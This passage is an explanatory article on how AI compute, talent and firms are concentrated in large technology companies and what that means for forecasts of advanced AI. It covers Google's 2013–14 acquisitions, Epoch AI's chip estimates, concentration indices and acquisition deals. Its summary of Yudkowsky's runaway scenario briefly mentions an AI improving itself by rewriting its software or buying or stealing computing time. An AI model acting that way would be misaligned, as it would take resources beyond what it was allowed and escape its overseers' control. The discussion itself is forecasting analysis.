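# Concentration of AI-relevant capabilities in large technology companies, and its place in forecasts of advanced AI

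## Where the question comes from: Google's purchases of 2013 and 2014

A few very large technology companies own much of the computing power that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on, and several are also strong in robotics, computer vision and brain science. Each is a conglomerate, meaning a company or a group under common control with several large businesses, of which AI is only one. Alphabet (Google's present parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are the usual examples. Anyone who forecasts advanced AI (AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work) has to decide how much this concentration matters. It might speed up or delay advanced AI, or it might not change the timing and affect only who develops it first.

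The question became concrete in the winter of 2013–14, when Google bought several robotics firms and then DeepMind, a British AI start-up.

### What Google bought

Google already employed Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had written popular books predicting human-level machines, as a director of engineering. It had also hired Geoffrey Hinton and bought his start-up, DNNresearch. According to the press article *Are the robots about to rise?* (2014), Hinton was probably the world's leading expert on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections.

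On 4 December 2013, Robohub's *Google buys up robotics companies from DRC* (2013) reported that Andy Rubin, the developer of the Android phone software, had acquired at least seven robotics companies with Google's backing. The purchases took about six months, according to the New York Times interview summarised in Robohub's *Apple, Amazon and now Google, it's a pretty exciting day for robotics*. On 14 December, Hauert's *Google buys Boston Dynamics* (2013) reported an eighth acquisition, Boston Dynamics.

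| Company | What it made | Date of the report | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaft | A humanoid robot with liquid-cooled electric actuators | 4 December 2013 | Unknown |
| Industrial Perception | Machine vision for robots that pick and unload boxes | 4 December 2013 | Unknown |
| Meka Robotics | Robot arms that yield on contact, safe to work beside | 4 December 2013 | Unknown |
| Redwood Robotics | Simple, low-cost robot arms (announced, never shown) | 4 December 2013 | Unknown |
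| Holomni | Powered wheels for vehicles that move in any direction | 4 December 2013 | Unknown |
| Bot & Dolly | Robotic camera control, used for the film *Gravity* | 4 December 2013 | Unknown |
| Autofuss | Advertisements filmed with robots | 4 December 2013 | Unknown |
| Boston Dynamics | Legged robots, with Pentagon money | 14 December 2013 | Unknown |
| Nest Labs | Internet-connected thermostats | Early 2014 | $3.2 billion |
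| DeepMind | Learning algorithms | Late January 2014 | $400–500 million (reported) |

The only figure for the eight robotics firms together is a guess by Brian Gerkey, head of the Open Source Robotics Foundation. He told Popular Science for *Why Is Google Building A Robot Army?* (2014) that the total was in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The DeepMind range comes from Kopytoff (2014), *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*. The £242 million in *Are the robots about to rise?* is about $408 million at that article's exchange rate, the bottom of the range. Even at the top of the range, Google paid at least six times as much for a thermostat maker as for DeepMind. The prices are a poor guide to what Google hoped to get from general AI.

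DeepMind had about 50 employees and no commercial product, but Kopytoff noted its recent paper on a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from experience, without instructions for any particular game. Using a single method for several tasks was a small step towards generality, which is why people who worried about advanced AI paid more attention to DeepMind than to the walking robots.

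According to NDTV's *Google adds to robotics division, acquires military contractor Boston Dynamics*, Google had said only that it considered its robotics division a "moonshot". Google uses that word for a project that attempts a large technical advance with a low chance of success and no revenue soon. eWeek, citing the New York Times, reported that Rubin spoke of needing "a 10-year vision" and that people who knew the project expected it to focus on electronics assembly and on competing with Amazon in retailing. The robotics group was separate from X, Google's laboratory for long-shot research.

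### Two readings on LessWrong

On 27 January 2014, a user of LessWrong, a discussion site whose readers are interested in the dangers of AI, started a thread titled *Google may be trying to take over the world* (2014). The user listed the machine-learning and robotics firms Google had bought and a life-extension company it had started. The user added that Google was now buying DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg openly aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine capable across the whole range of human thinking. The user asked whether Google was trying to bring about the events of *Accelerando*, a novel about runaway technological change, and whether anyone had politely talked to the company about not killing all humans by accident.

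The replies contain two opposite predictions, which are not equally explicit. The first is that a single owner of eyes, arms, legs and learning software will combine them and reach general AI. The opening list suggests this, but no commenter argued for it step by step. Several did argue that Google meant to build general AI and had the means. One pointed to the company's resources and record of technical success, and asked why it would not set DeepMind's people to work on AGI.

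Those who took this view could cite Larry Page, Google's co-founder. The blog post *Google and AI* (dmodha, 2007) reports that, at a science conference in February 2007, Page guessed that AI would turn out to be "a lot of computation" more than clever algorithms. He reasoned that human DNA compresses to about 600 megabytes, so the brain's algorithms are "probably not that complicated". If he was right, the scarce ingredient is computation, which a company like Google has in bulk. But the inference is weaker than it looks, because the size of the genome is some evidence of how long the algorithms are and very little evidence of how hard they are to find. Even short programs can be extremely difficult to discover.

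A DeepMind investor told the technology site Re/code that Google had embarked on "a Manhattan project of AI", a remark that *Are the robots about to rise?* repeated. His opinion should be given less weight because he had just sold his stake in the team he was praising. Google did not yet have a plan to combine DeepMind with its robots and self-driving cars. These would clearly need some kind of AI, but Kopytoff found it unclear whether DeepMind would have anything to do with them.

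The other prediction is that the purchases would slow general AI down. A commenter in the LessWrong thread called buying AGI start-ups and putting their programmers to work on smart cars "a quite good move to stall UFAI" (unfriendly AI, meaning a machine whose goals clash with human interests). People who would otherwise have worked on general intelligence would instead work on a product that doesn't require it. When someone asked why Google would waste DeepMind's talent this way, the only motive anyone offered was nervousness about unfriendly AI. Another participant objected that the wish to build AGI may be a response to the market, not a fixed trait of certain programmers as the argument assumed. This is a good objection, because if money draws people to the problem, others will replace any team that is taken off it.

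Press reports did give the delay prediction some support. The analysts whom Kopytoff interviewed expected DeepMind's work to go into Google's products, and he listed search results, advertisements, photo tags and voice recognition as likely uses. An update in the thread reported that DeepMind was joining Google's search team under Jeff Dean, one of the company's senior engineers. In robotics, Gerkey feared that some of the best minds would "disappear, in the classic way, into the Googleplex" and work in secret, which he thought would be a loss to the field. But Popular Science reported that he also expected the purchases to attract venture capital to other robotics start-ups, which is a reason to expect faster progress. Nobody in the thread tried to show that Google's products absorbed more effort than its money generated, or that the same fifty people got less done on general AI with Google's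 computers than without them, though a confident prediction of delay would require both.

One commenter cited *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), published a few months earlier by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI). The commenter claimed that Google was the only organisation the paper named as a possible source of an intelligence explosion, a process in which machines design ever better machines. The passage quoted in the thread is more cautious. Yudkowsky thought Google worth mentioning, and wrote that Page had publicly expressed an interest in "real AI" and that Google funded some researchers in the field. But as far as he knew, this was "still at the level of blue-sky work on basic algorithms", and he did not take it for an attempt to produce such a machine within five years.

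### Owning, controlling and using

Both predictions slide from what Google owned to what Google would do. Three verbs need keeping apart here.

A company owns a capability when it holds legal title to the relevant shares, chips, patents or data. Google owned Boston Dynamics once the sale was complete, regardless of what it then did with the robots.

To control a capability is to decide what it is for and who may have it. An owner usually does, but not always. DeepMind reportedly insisted on an ethics board before it would agree to the sale, and the board was to devise rules for how Google could and could not use the technology. To the extent that such rules bind, the company owns the laboratory without fully controlling it. (One LessWrong commenter suspected that the board would deal with humbler matters, such as keeping drug companies' advertising money from colouring the answers to medical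 searches.)

A company can use a capability without owning or controlling it. In 2011, two years before buying Autofuss, Google hired the firm to film a commercial in which industrial robots handled a Nexus phone, according to Popular Science. Companies also sometimes leave what they have bought unused. A forecast that starts from a list of a company's holdings assumes that the company can direct them and that it will, and either assumption can be wrong even if the other is right.

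A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best level of its day. Some frontier developers are divisions of a conglomerate, as at Google. Others are independent labs, which are not part of a conglomerate, though conglomerates may hold shares in them. The leading examples are OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which existed in January 2014. DeepMind was the closest equivalent in 2013, but it lost its independence when Google bought it.

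### When, who, and by what margin

The two LessWrong predictions could both come true. Google might delay advanced AI by moving DeepMind's staff to advertising for some years, and still be the first to build it. The delay prediction is about when advanced AI will arrive, while the prediction about combining the parts is mainly about who will build it. Neither settles how far ahead of the others the first builder will be. Yudkowsky discusses all three questions, and his treatment shows how different they are.

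Yudkowsky was pessimistic about forecasting the date. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had calculated in the 1980s how large a computer would need to be to match the human brain. Computers of that size arrived in 2008, years earlier than Moravec had predicted, without producing human-level AI. Yudkowsky thought the amount of hardware AI requires was far more uncertain than hardware growth, and that multiplying a predictable number by an unpredictable one gives an unpredictable result. He summarized his view as "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" His median date and that of his colleague Carl Shulman were forty-five years apart. A delay of a few years because some programmers were working on search would have been too small to detect within that range.

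Yudkowsky reasoned that the project with the cleverest researchers would have the advantage if better algorithms mattered more than hardware, and that the project with the most computing power would have it if hardware mattered more. Page's 2007 guess implies that hardware matters more, which would favor companies like his own. Yudkowsky wanted data on how the advantage of smarter researchers compares with that of a thousand times the computing power, but he did not expect to get it.

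The margin depends on a quantity he calls k, by analogy with a nuclear pile, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. For AI, k is the return on reinvested thinking, or how much further improvement a given improvement makes possible. If k is below one, the process dies out. For example, if work *w* on its own design raises an AI's performance only by log(*w*), reinvesting the gain yields log(*w* + log(*w*)), and the next round adds even less. With k slightly above one, AI speeds up growth as earlier technologies did, and each system contributes only a small part of the total. With k far above one, the first system to cross the threshold pulls ahead of the rest, and a seven-day lead becomes too large for any competitor to close.

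Whether a lead grows also depends on whether knowledge spreads to competitors. Yudkowsky gives the example of China, which was growing faster than Australia because it could easily import knowledge that others had already worked out. Chimpanzees fell further behind early humans because humans' useful genes never reached them. His conditions for one project to pull far ahead of the rest include a small number of leading projects and a habit of not publishing. If many projects trade their improvements, the leaders stay close together. He leaned towards expecting one project to pull far ahead, but he had become less sure because of arguments from the economist Robin Hanson and the rapid progress of chess programs after programmers began sharing code.

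Concentrated ownership bears on both of those conditions. Fewer owners may mean fewer projects, and research done privately inside companies, as Gerkey feared would happen in robotics, spreads more slowly. Owning the machines may matter as well. In Yudkowsky's runaway scenario, the AI improves itself by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing time on far more computers. A company with enough idle servers could supply those computers itself. But he also points out that if the returns are high enough, one project wins outright however many there were at the start, and that when k is below one there is no runaway. The number of owners can affect the margin only between those extremes.

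## Computing power: who owns it and who uses it

Compute, the computing power of specialised AI chips, is often owned by one company and used by another. OpenAI probably used more AI chips at the end of 2025 than any other frontier developer, but it owned hardly any of them.

The fullest public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on the AI industry. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated peak speed of an H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022, which is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Epoch AI converts other chips to this unit by dividing their peak speed by the H100's. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

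### How Epoch estimates ownership

Companies seldom disclose how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates the number sold from chip companies' revenue and average prices, then divides that total among the buyers. It focuses mostly on Nvidia, whose chips made up over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

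Nvidia has told investors that its largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue through 2024 and 2025. It does not break this down by company, so Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue up to January 2025 to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Alphabet. Data centres brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, so Microsoft's 19% of the total is roughly 21% of data-centre revenue. Omdia, a market-research firm, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000.

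Epoch then compares the result with the buyers' spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during a year of rapid AI investment. Epoch thought this unlikely and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

The last step is a Monte Carlo model, which picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, calculates the size of each company's fleet, and repeats this many times. Epoch reports the median of the results, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as a 90% interval. Two companies' intervals can overlap even when there is little doubt which company owns more, because both intervals include the same uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold in total.

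The split among buyers is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch extrapolated the 2025 shares largely from analysts' figures for 2024, although Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in the year before. Nvidia's own figure covers four cloud companies, including Oracle, in some quarters and also includes Meta in others. Epoch had only one outside estimate for Oracle, covering one year. Capital spending is a poor check on the estimates for Amazon, which also builds warehouses, and for Google, which spends heavily on chips of its own design.

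The errors in these estimates can be large. In March 2026 Epoch AI (2026) cut its estimate of the number of Amazon-designed Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure. Each Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's rated speed, so the revision removed about 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Amazon's estimated fleet.

Epoch also uses "ownership" in a looser sense than legal title. It assigns chips informally, and some of the compute it credits to a technology company may belong partly to a data-centre developer or outside investors.

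### Five companies with 71%

Using this method, Epoch AI calculated that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The industry calls these five companies hyperscalers because they own the largest fleets of data centres. Epoch left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data for that quarter were not yet final.

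An older estimate of the five companies' share, given as "about two-thirds" in Epoch AI's newsletter, is still in circulation. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once among the unnamed owners, and had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Removing the duplicates would raise a share of 67.6% to 71%, so the correction probably explains the difference.

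| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of about 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17.5% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12.5% |
| Meta | 2.31 million | 11.5% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |

The Google and Meta figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), with 90% intervals of 4.25 to 5.85 million for Google and 1.87 to 2.84 million for Meta. The other three come from a Network World article about Epoch's data, reposted by longform.social. That article probably contains at least one error. It says Amazon uses AMD's chips and its own in about equal parts, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes most of the compute of every hyperscaler except Google to Nvidia. The totals still seem sound, since the five add up to about 71%.

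Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta. That figure excludes chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch later estimated the smuggled chips at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of all compute in China.

These shares may already be out of date. The computing capacity that chip companies add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Epoch's Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimated that about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips shipped in the third quarter of 2026, with a capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents. That is two-fifths of the computing capacity Google owned nine months earlier.

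### Google's own chips

Google leads the table because of its tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that it designs, which supplied 3.73 million of its 4.98 million H100-equivalents. Google has developed seven generations of TPUs with Broadcom, a chip company, since 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). The other hyperscalers now have their own chips too, but Epoch AI left Meta's and Microsoft's out of its count because the volumes are small.

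Google gets cheaper compute by designing its own chips. Epoch cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, that an hour on Google's TPU v7 costs 44% less over the chip's life than an hour on Nvidia's GB200, which has a similar rated speed. Google also pays no profit margin to a cloud company. Epoch concludes that DeepMind's compute probably costs less than half of what a lab pays to rent Nvidia chips. A forecaster who compares budgets will therefore underrate Google, because it gets more computation per dollar than OpenAI does.

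The apparent size of Google's lead depends partly on the unit. The H100-equivalent measures peak arithmetic, which suits training models. Running a model for many users at once depends more on memory and on the links between chips, and Epoch has built a second index for that. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports Epoch's results. In mid-2026 Nvidia's newest family of chips, Blackwell, made up half of the world's peak computing power but 73% of its estimated capacity for running AI agents. Owners with many Blackwell chips would therefore have a larger share under the second index. But when Epoch tested that index on one model, a Blackwell system achieved only about half the throughput the index implied.

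Epoch counts every TPU as Google's through the end of 2025. That will become harder to defend, because the company that designed a chip will soon be a poor guide to who owns it. SemiAnalysis reported that Google had begun to sell TPU systems to outside customers and that Anthropic wanted at least a million of the chips. Anthropic has since arranged for about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. By comparison, all the data centres OpenAI used at the end of 2025 drew about 1.9 gigawatts. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has brought in the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to help finance more than 20 gigawatts of new capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

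### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, published in September 2026, gives detailed estimates of compute use. They cover all the compute that five frontier developers had for research, training and running their models at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million in operation | Share of the five's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
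| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 10.9% | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 9.9% | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7.4% | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6.2% | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.8% | 10.0% |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Newly sold chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The five developers together used 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million and 51% of 12 million. The last two columns of the table are divisions of Epoch's medians, and the fourth column uses the 16 million figure. SpaceXAI is the AI unit of SpaceX, formerly the separate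 company xAI.

The OpenAI estimate is one of the firmer ones. The company disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, and Epoch converted this to chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave almost the same figure, 1.64 million. The Anthropic estimate relies on a less reliable source, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much power its rival had. Epoch widened the interval to allow for bias. It also noted that Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power.

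Google and Meta do not publish how much of their compute goes to their AI labs, and Epoch acknowledges that its estimates involve a good deal of guesswork. Its interval for DeepMind runs from well below its median for OpenAI to well above it, so it is unclear which lab had more compute. Still, the estimates suggest that OpenAI, which owned almost no compute, had the use of at least roughly as much as DeepMind, whose parent company, Google, owned more than any other company in the world.

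### Why owners and users differ

In Epoch's median estimates, Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents, of which about 69%, or 3.42 million, were installed and running. According to Alphabet's chief financial officer, about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud, which rents computing to other firms. Epoch guesses that 35% of the cloud half ran DeepMind's models for business customers. Most of the rest, about 1.1 million, went to outside customers, including Anthropic. Epoch assigns DeepMind 57% of the half that Google kept for itself. The remaining 0.7 million or so were used for advertising, search, translation, maps and Google's other products. Altogether, DeepMind's work and models used about 46% of the running capacity.

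Meta has no cloud business, but it uses recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts and advertisements each user sees. These are now large neural networks that take a great deal of computing to train and run. Epoch's median estimate is that Meta's AI lab uses 52% of the company's chips in operation and the recommenders use nearly all the rest. Its range for the lab's share is 33% to 81%, and it calls the estimate "pretty rough".

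Independent labs rent their computing power from cloud companies. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company whose business is renting out AI chips. In 2025, Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Amazon's data center campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips by the end of that year. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also own shares in labs that rent from them.

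A lab that rents chips can use them and has much of the control over them for the length of the contract. A cloud company that has signed a multi-year contract cannot simply hand the machines to its own researchers. But a lab's models sometimes run on compute that the lab does not direct. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own servers, and Epoch thinks this may involve up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's fleet. Epoch follows each lab's own accounting, so its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are not quite comparable. It leaves these servers out of OpenAI's figure because OpenAI did not pay for them and booked only 20% of the revenue. It includes the equivalent servers for Anthropic, about 10% of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them and books all the revenue.

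SpaceX's data centres show how quickly the users of computing power can change. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only large company solely developing AI that owned most of the compute it used. Epoch's May newsletter reports that Anthropic then agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its total cloud bill for 2025. By September SpaceX was also renting capacity to Google. Anyone who had counted Colossus 1 as an advantage for its owner's models would have been wrong within a year.

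### Three measures of concentration

The usual single-number measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all holders. The index is 10,000 (100²) if one company holds everything and 100 if a hundred companies hold equal shares. Squaring gives extra weight to large holders, so a company with 20% adds four times as much to the index as one with 10%.

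For ownership of the world's AI chips, the five hyperscalers contribute

25² + 17.5² + 12.5² + 11.5² + 5² ≈ 1,240.

The other owners hold the remaining 28.5%. If they are all tiny, they add almost nothing to the index. None is larger than Oracle, so they could add at most about 140, if five of them held 5% each and a sixth held the rest. The index for ownership therefore lies between about 1,240 and 1,380.

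For use, measured against all 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, the five developers contribute

10.9² + 9.9² + 7.4² + 6.2² + 3.8² ≈ 325.

This also assumes that every other user is small. If only 12 million were in operation, the result would be about 580.

The third calculation uses the same five developers but takes their shares of their own combined total:

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200.

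Under the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's December 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. By that standard, compute at the frontier is highly concentrated, while ownership of AI chips is below the threshold and overall use of AI chips is far below it. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the threshold at 2,500, which none of the three exceeds.

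The third result depends heavily on the decision to count only five companies. Five equal companies would score 2,000, the minimum for a market of five, so the index would exceed the 1,800 line whatever their shares. Epoch chose these five because it believes they have the most compute, and it has so far covered only American developers. Adding the leading Chinese labs, or the smaller AI groups inside Microsoft and Amazon, would lower the index.

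Even so, the frontier measure captures changes that the ownership measure does not. If Anthropic had already been renting Colossus 1 at the end of 2025, 300,000 H100-equivalents would have counted toward Anthropic instead of SpaceXAI. That would have raised the index by about 140 points, from about 2,220 to 2,360, without any chip changing owner. Under the 2023 guidelines, a merger in a highly concentrated market is presumed harmful if it adds more than 100 points.

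Use is the better measure for forecasting which developer can train the largest model next year, because a chip that ranks Instagram posts does not help train a frontier model. Over a longer period ownership matters more, because owners can reassign their chips as contracts end. If Google gave DeepMind all 3.42 million of its running H100-equivalents, DeepMind would have nearly twice as much compute as OpenAI. That is unlikely, because Google would lose its cloud revenue and much of the computing that supports its advertising. But Google could make a smaller shift at any time, and OpenAI has no equivalent reserve.

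Concentration is much higher further up the supply chain, which makes those stages more relevant to forecasts of bottlenecks. Nvidia's 66% share alone adds about 4,400 to the concentration index for AI chip design. Almost all the leading designers depend on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. An accident at TSMC or a blockade of Taiwan would hold back Google and OpenAI alike, so this kind of concentration is more likely to affect when advanced AI arrives than who builds it.

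Use is also becoming more concentrated. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. A deliberately simple projection in Epoch's May newsletter starts OpenAI and Anthropic with a combined 20% of the world's operating compute and assumes they keep growing a third faster than the total. They would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. An 80% share split between two companies would put the index for use worldwide at 3,200 or more, about ten times the present figure, even if they still owned none of the chips. Epoch expects that well before then, the growth of the largest labs will depend on how fast the world can produce chips, because there would be little compute left to take from other users.

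## How capabilities pass into large companies: takeovers, licence-and-hire deals, shareholdings and recruitment

Computing power is easy to transfer between companies, as Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 showed, but skilled people and the software they write are harder to move. Large companies get them in four ways: they take over a company, license a start-up's technology and hire its staff without buying it, buy some of a company's shares, or recruit people one at a time. The method affects how much control the large company gains and whether a competition authority examines the deal beforehand.

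| Deal | Date | Form | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | Licence and hire | $650 million |
| Nvidia and Run:ai | 2024 | Takeover | $700 million |
| Meta and Scale AI | 2025 | 49% stake and hire of the chief executive | $15 billion |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | Licence and hire | $20 billion |
| SpaceX and Cursor | 2026 | Takeover | $60 billion |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face | September 2026 | Takeover, awaiting completion | $12.9 billion |
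| AMD and World Labs | September 2026 | Takeover | $8.2 billion |
| Amazon and Decart | November 2026 | Purchase of software and hire, awaiting completion | $7.5 billion |

### Takeovers

In a takeover, the buyer gets legal title to everything the company owned, including its code, patents, data and contracts. It becomes the employer of the staff but cannot make them stay. It also cannot make suppliers and customers keep dealing with the company once their contracts allow them to leave.

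Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers publish AI models for others to download. The site hosts more than three million models and has 18 million users, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Nvidia will own the site and employ the people who run it, but most of the models belong to the developers who published them. About $11.9 billion of the price goes to Hugging Face's investors. Employees who move to Nvidia will receive up to about $1 billion more in shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*.

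Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that Hugging Face will support other makers' chips and that users won't need Nvidia's. Commentators pointed out that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make models run fastest on its own hardware. US Department of Justice officials have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic channel for distributing AI, and how Nvidia might use the site against its rivals, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

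SpaceX's purchase of Cursor shows that much of a company's capability can depend on technology it does not own. Cursor makes a programming tool that relies partly on other developers' models, including OpenAI's. SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, with its own shares. OpenAI then announced that it would withdraw its models from Cursor in November 2026, because it could not be sure that SpaceX, which has a competing AI unit, would keep to the contract. By contrast, SpaceX's takeover of xAI in February 2026 hardly changed who controlled xAI, since Elon Musk ran both companies.

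The chip company AMD agreed to buy World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional scenes, on 28 September 2026. Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) reported the completion on 17 November. Fei-Fei Li, the start-up's co-founder and a leading researcher in computer vision, became AMD's chief scientist. Sriram and Basil's *AMD acquires World Labs in $8.2 billion deal* reports that AMD expects the team's research to show what future AI programs will demand of its chips. AMD could already learn some of this as an investor, but the takeover also let it decide what the team works on. Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* notes that AMD and Nvidia had both invested in World Labs in February, and that AMD's engineers had been working with the start-up to make its models run better.

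In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the antitrust agencies of acquisitions above a certain size. The European Union's ordinary thresholds depend on revenue, so they can miss start-ups that are important but sell very little. Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps businesses manage their AI chips, fell below the EU threshold. The European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of the company only because Italy's competition authority asked it to (*Nvidia's $700 million Run:ai acquisition faces EU antitrust scrutiny*, Profit by Pakistan Today, 2024). The Commission approved the purchase without conditions in December 2024.

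### Licence-and-hire deals

When a large company buys a start-up, the investors normally sell their shares at an agreed price and many of the employees move to the buyer. Raines, in *Amazon acquires AI startup one employee at a time*, contrasts this with Microsoft's deal with Inflection, a two-year-old AI developer. Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection $650 million for a licence to its technology and hired most of its employees, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Inflection's investors kept their shares, and the company still owned its models.

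Microsoft got the people and the right to use the code, but not ownership of the code or the patents, and it could not stop Inflection from licensing the same technology to someone else. These limits matter less than they seem to, because AI models go out of date quickly and a team that has built one can build a better one with its new employer's computers.

Amazon made two deals of this kind in 2024. It hired most of the researchers at Adept, which had set out to build general AI and had struggled with the cost of training models. *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that Adept kept about a third of its employees and received around $25 million, while investors who had put in $414 million roughly got their money back. Amazon said the deal was not an acquisition, since it had no interest in owning Adept's business or technology. Amazon also hired three co-founders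 and about a quarter of the staff of Covariant, a robotics company, and took a non-exclusive licence to a robot-control model. Covariant maintained a few hundred robots, while Amazon had more than 750,000 (*Amazon Boosted by Covariant*). The buyer in such a deal may be able to use the technology on a scale that the start-up could not.

The deals have since become much larger. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence from Groq, a designer of AI chips, and hired its founder, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC To Reportedly Closely Review Big Tech Talent Deals From Startups*. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* puts the deal at $20 billion but calls it a purchase. The Asianet Newsable article also lists Google's deal with Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, and Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI, whose chief executive went to lead Meta's AI lab.

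Licence-and-hire deals may not have to be reported under American merger law. Mondaq's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions In Tech Industry* explains that the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act covers purchases of assets, voting shares, and controlling interests in businesses that are not corporations. It does not cover job offers, and companies have treated non-exclusive licences as exempt too. But the Act forbids companies to structure a deal to avoid notification, and the antitrust agencies can challenge a deal even if it did not have to be reported.

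Amazon's deal with Decart, announced on 23 November 2026, is closer to a takeover. Decart's main asset is software that makes AI models run faster and lets customers move them between Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's chips. Amazon is buying this software outright and hiring the three founders and their researchers and engineers. It is not buying Decart's own models, which edit live video and simulate physical scenes, according to a Bloomberg source in NDTV Profit's *Amazon to Pay About $7.5 Billion For Decart AI Assets*. The deal needs regulatory clearance. Wrobel's *Amazon to buy Israeli startup Decart for a reported $7.5 billion* reported that Decart had about 120 employees, so the price of about $7.5 billion comes to more than $60 million per employee.

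A chip company might pay so much for software because customers hesitate to leave Nvidia. Mint points to CUDA, the programming system for Nvidia's chips, which AI developers have built on for years. Moving to another chip means rewriting and retesting programs, and Decart's software reduces that work. This also gives other chip companies reason to worry about what Amazon will do with the software. It helps customers switch between Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, but if Amazon stops maintaining the versions for the other two, it will only help them switch to Amazon's.

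### Shareholdings

A shareholder owns part of a company's value, but the terms of the investment determine whether it also gets votes or access to the technology. OpenAI's terms differ a great deal from Anthropic's.

| Shareholder | Share of OpenAI | Share of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025, probably about 23% since | Under 5% |
| Amazon | About 5% | 14.7% |
| Google | None reported | 13.7% |
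| Nvidia | About 3–4% | Under 5% |

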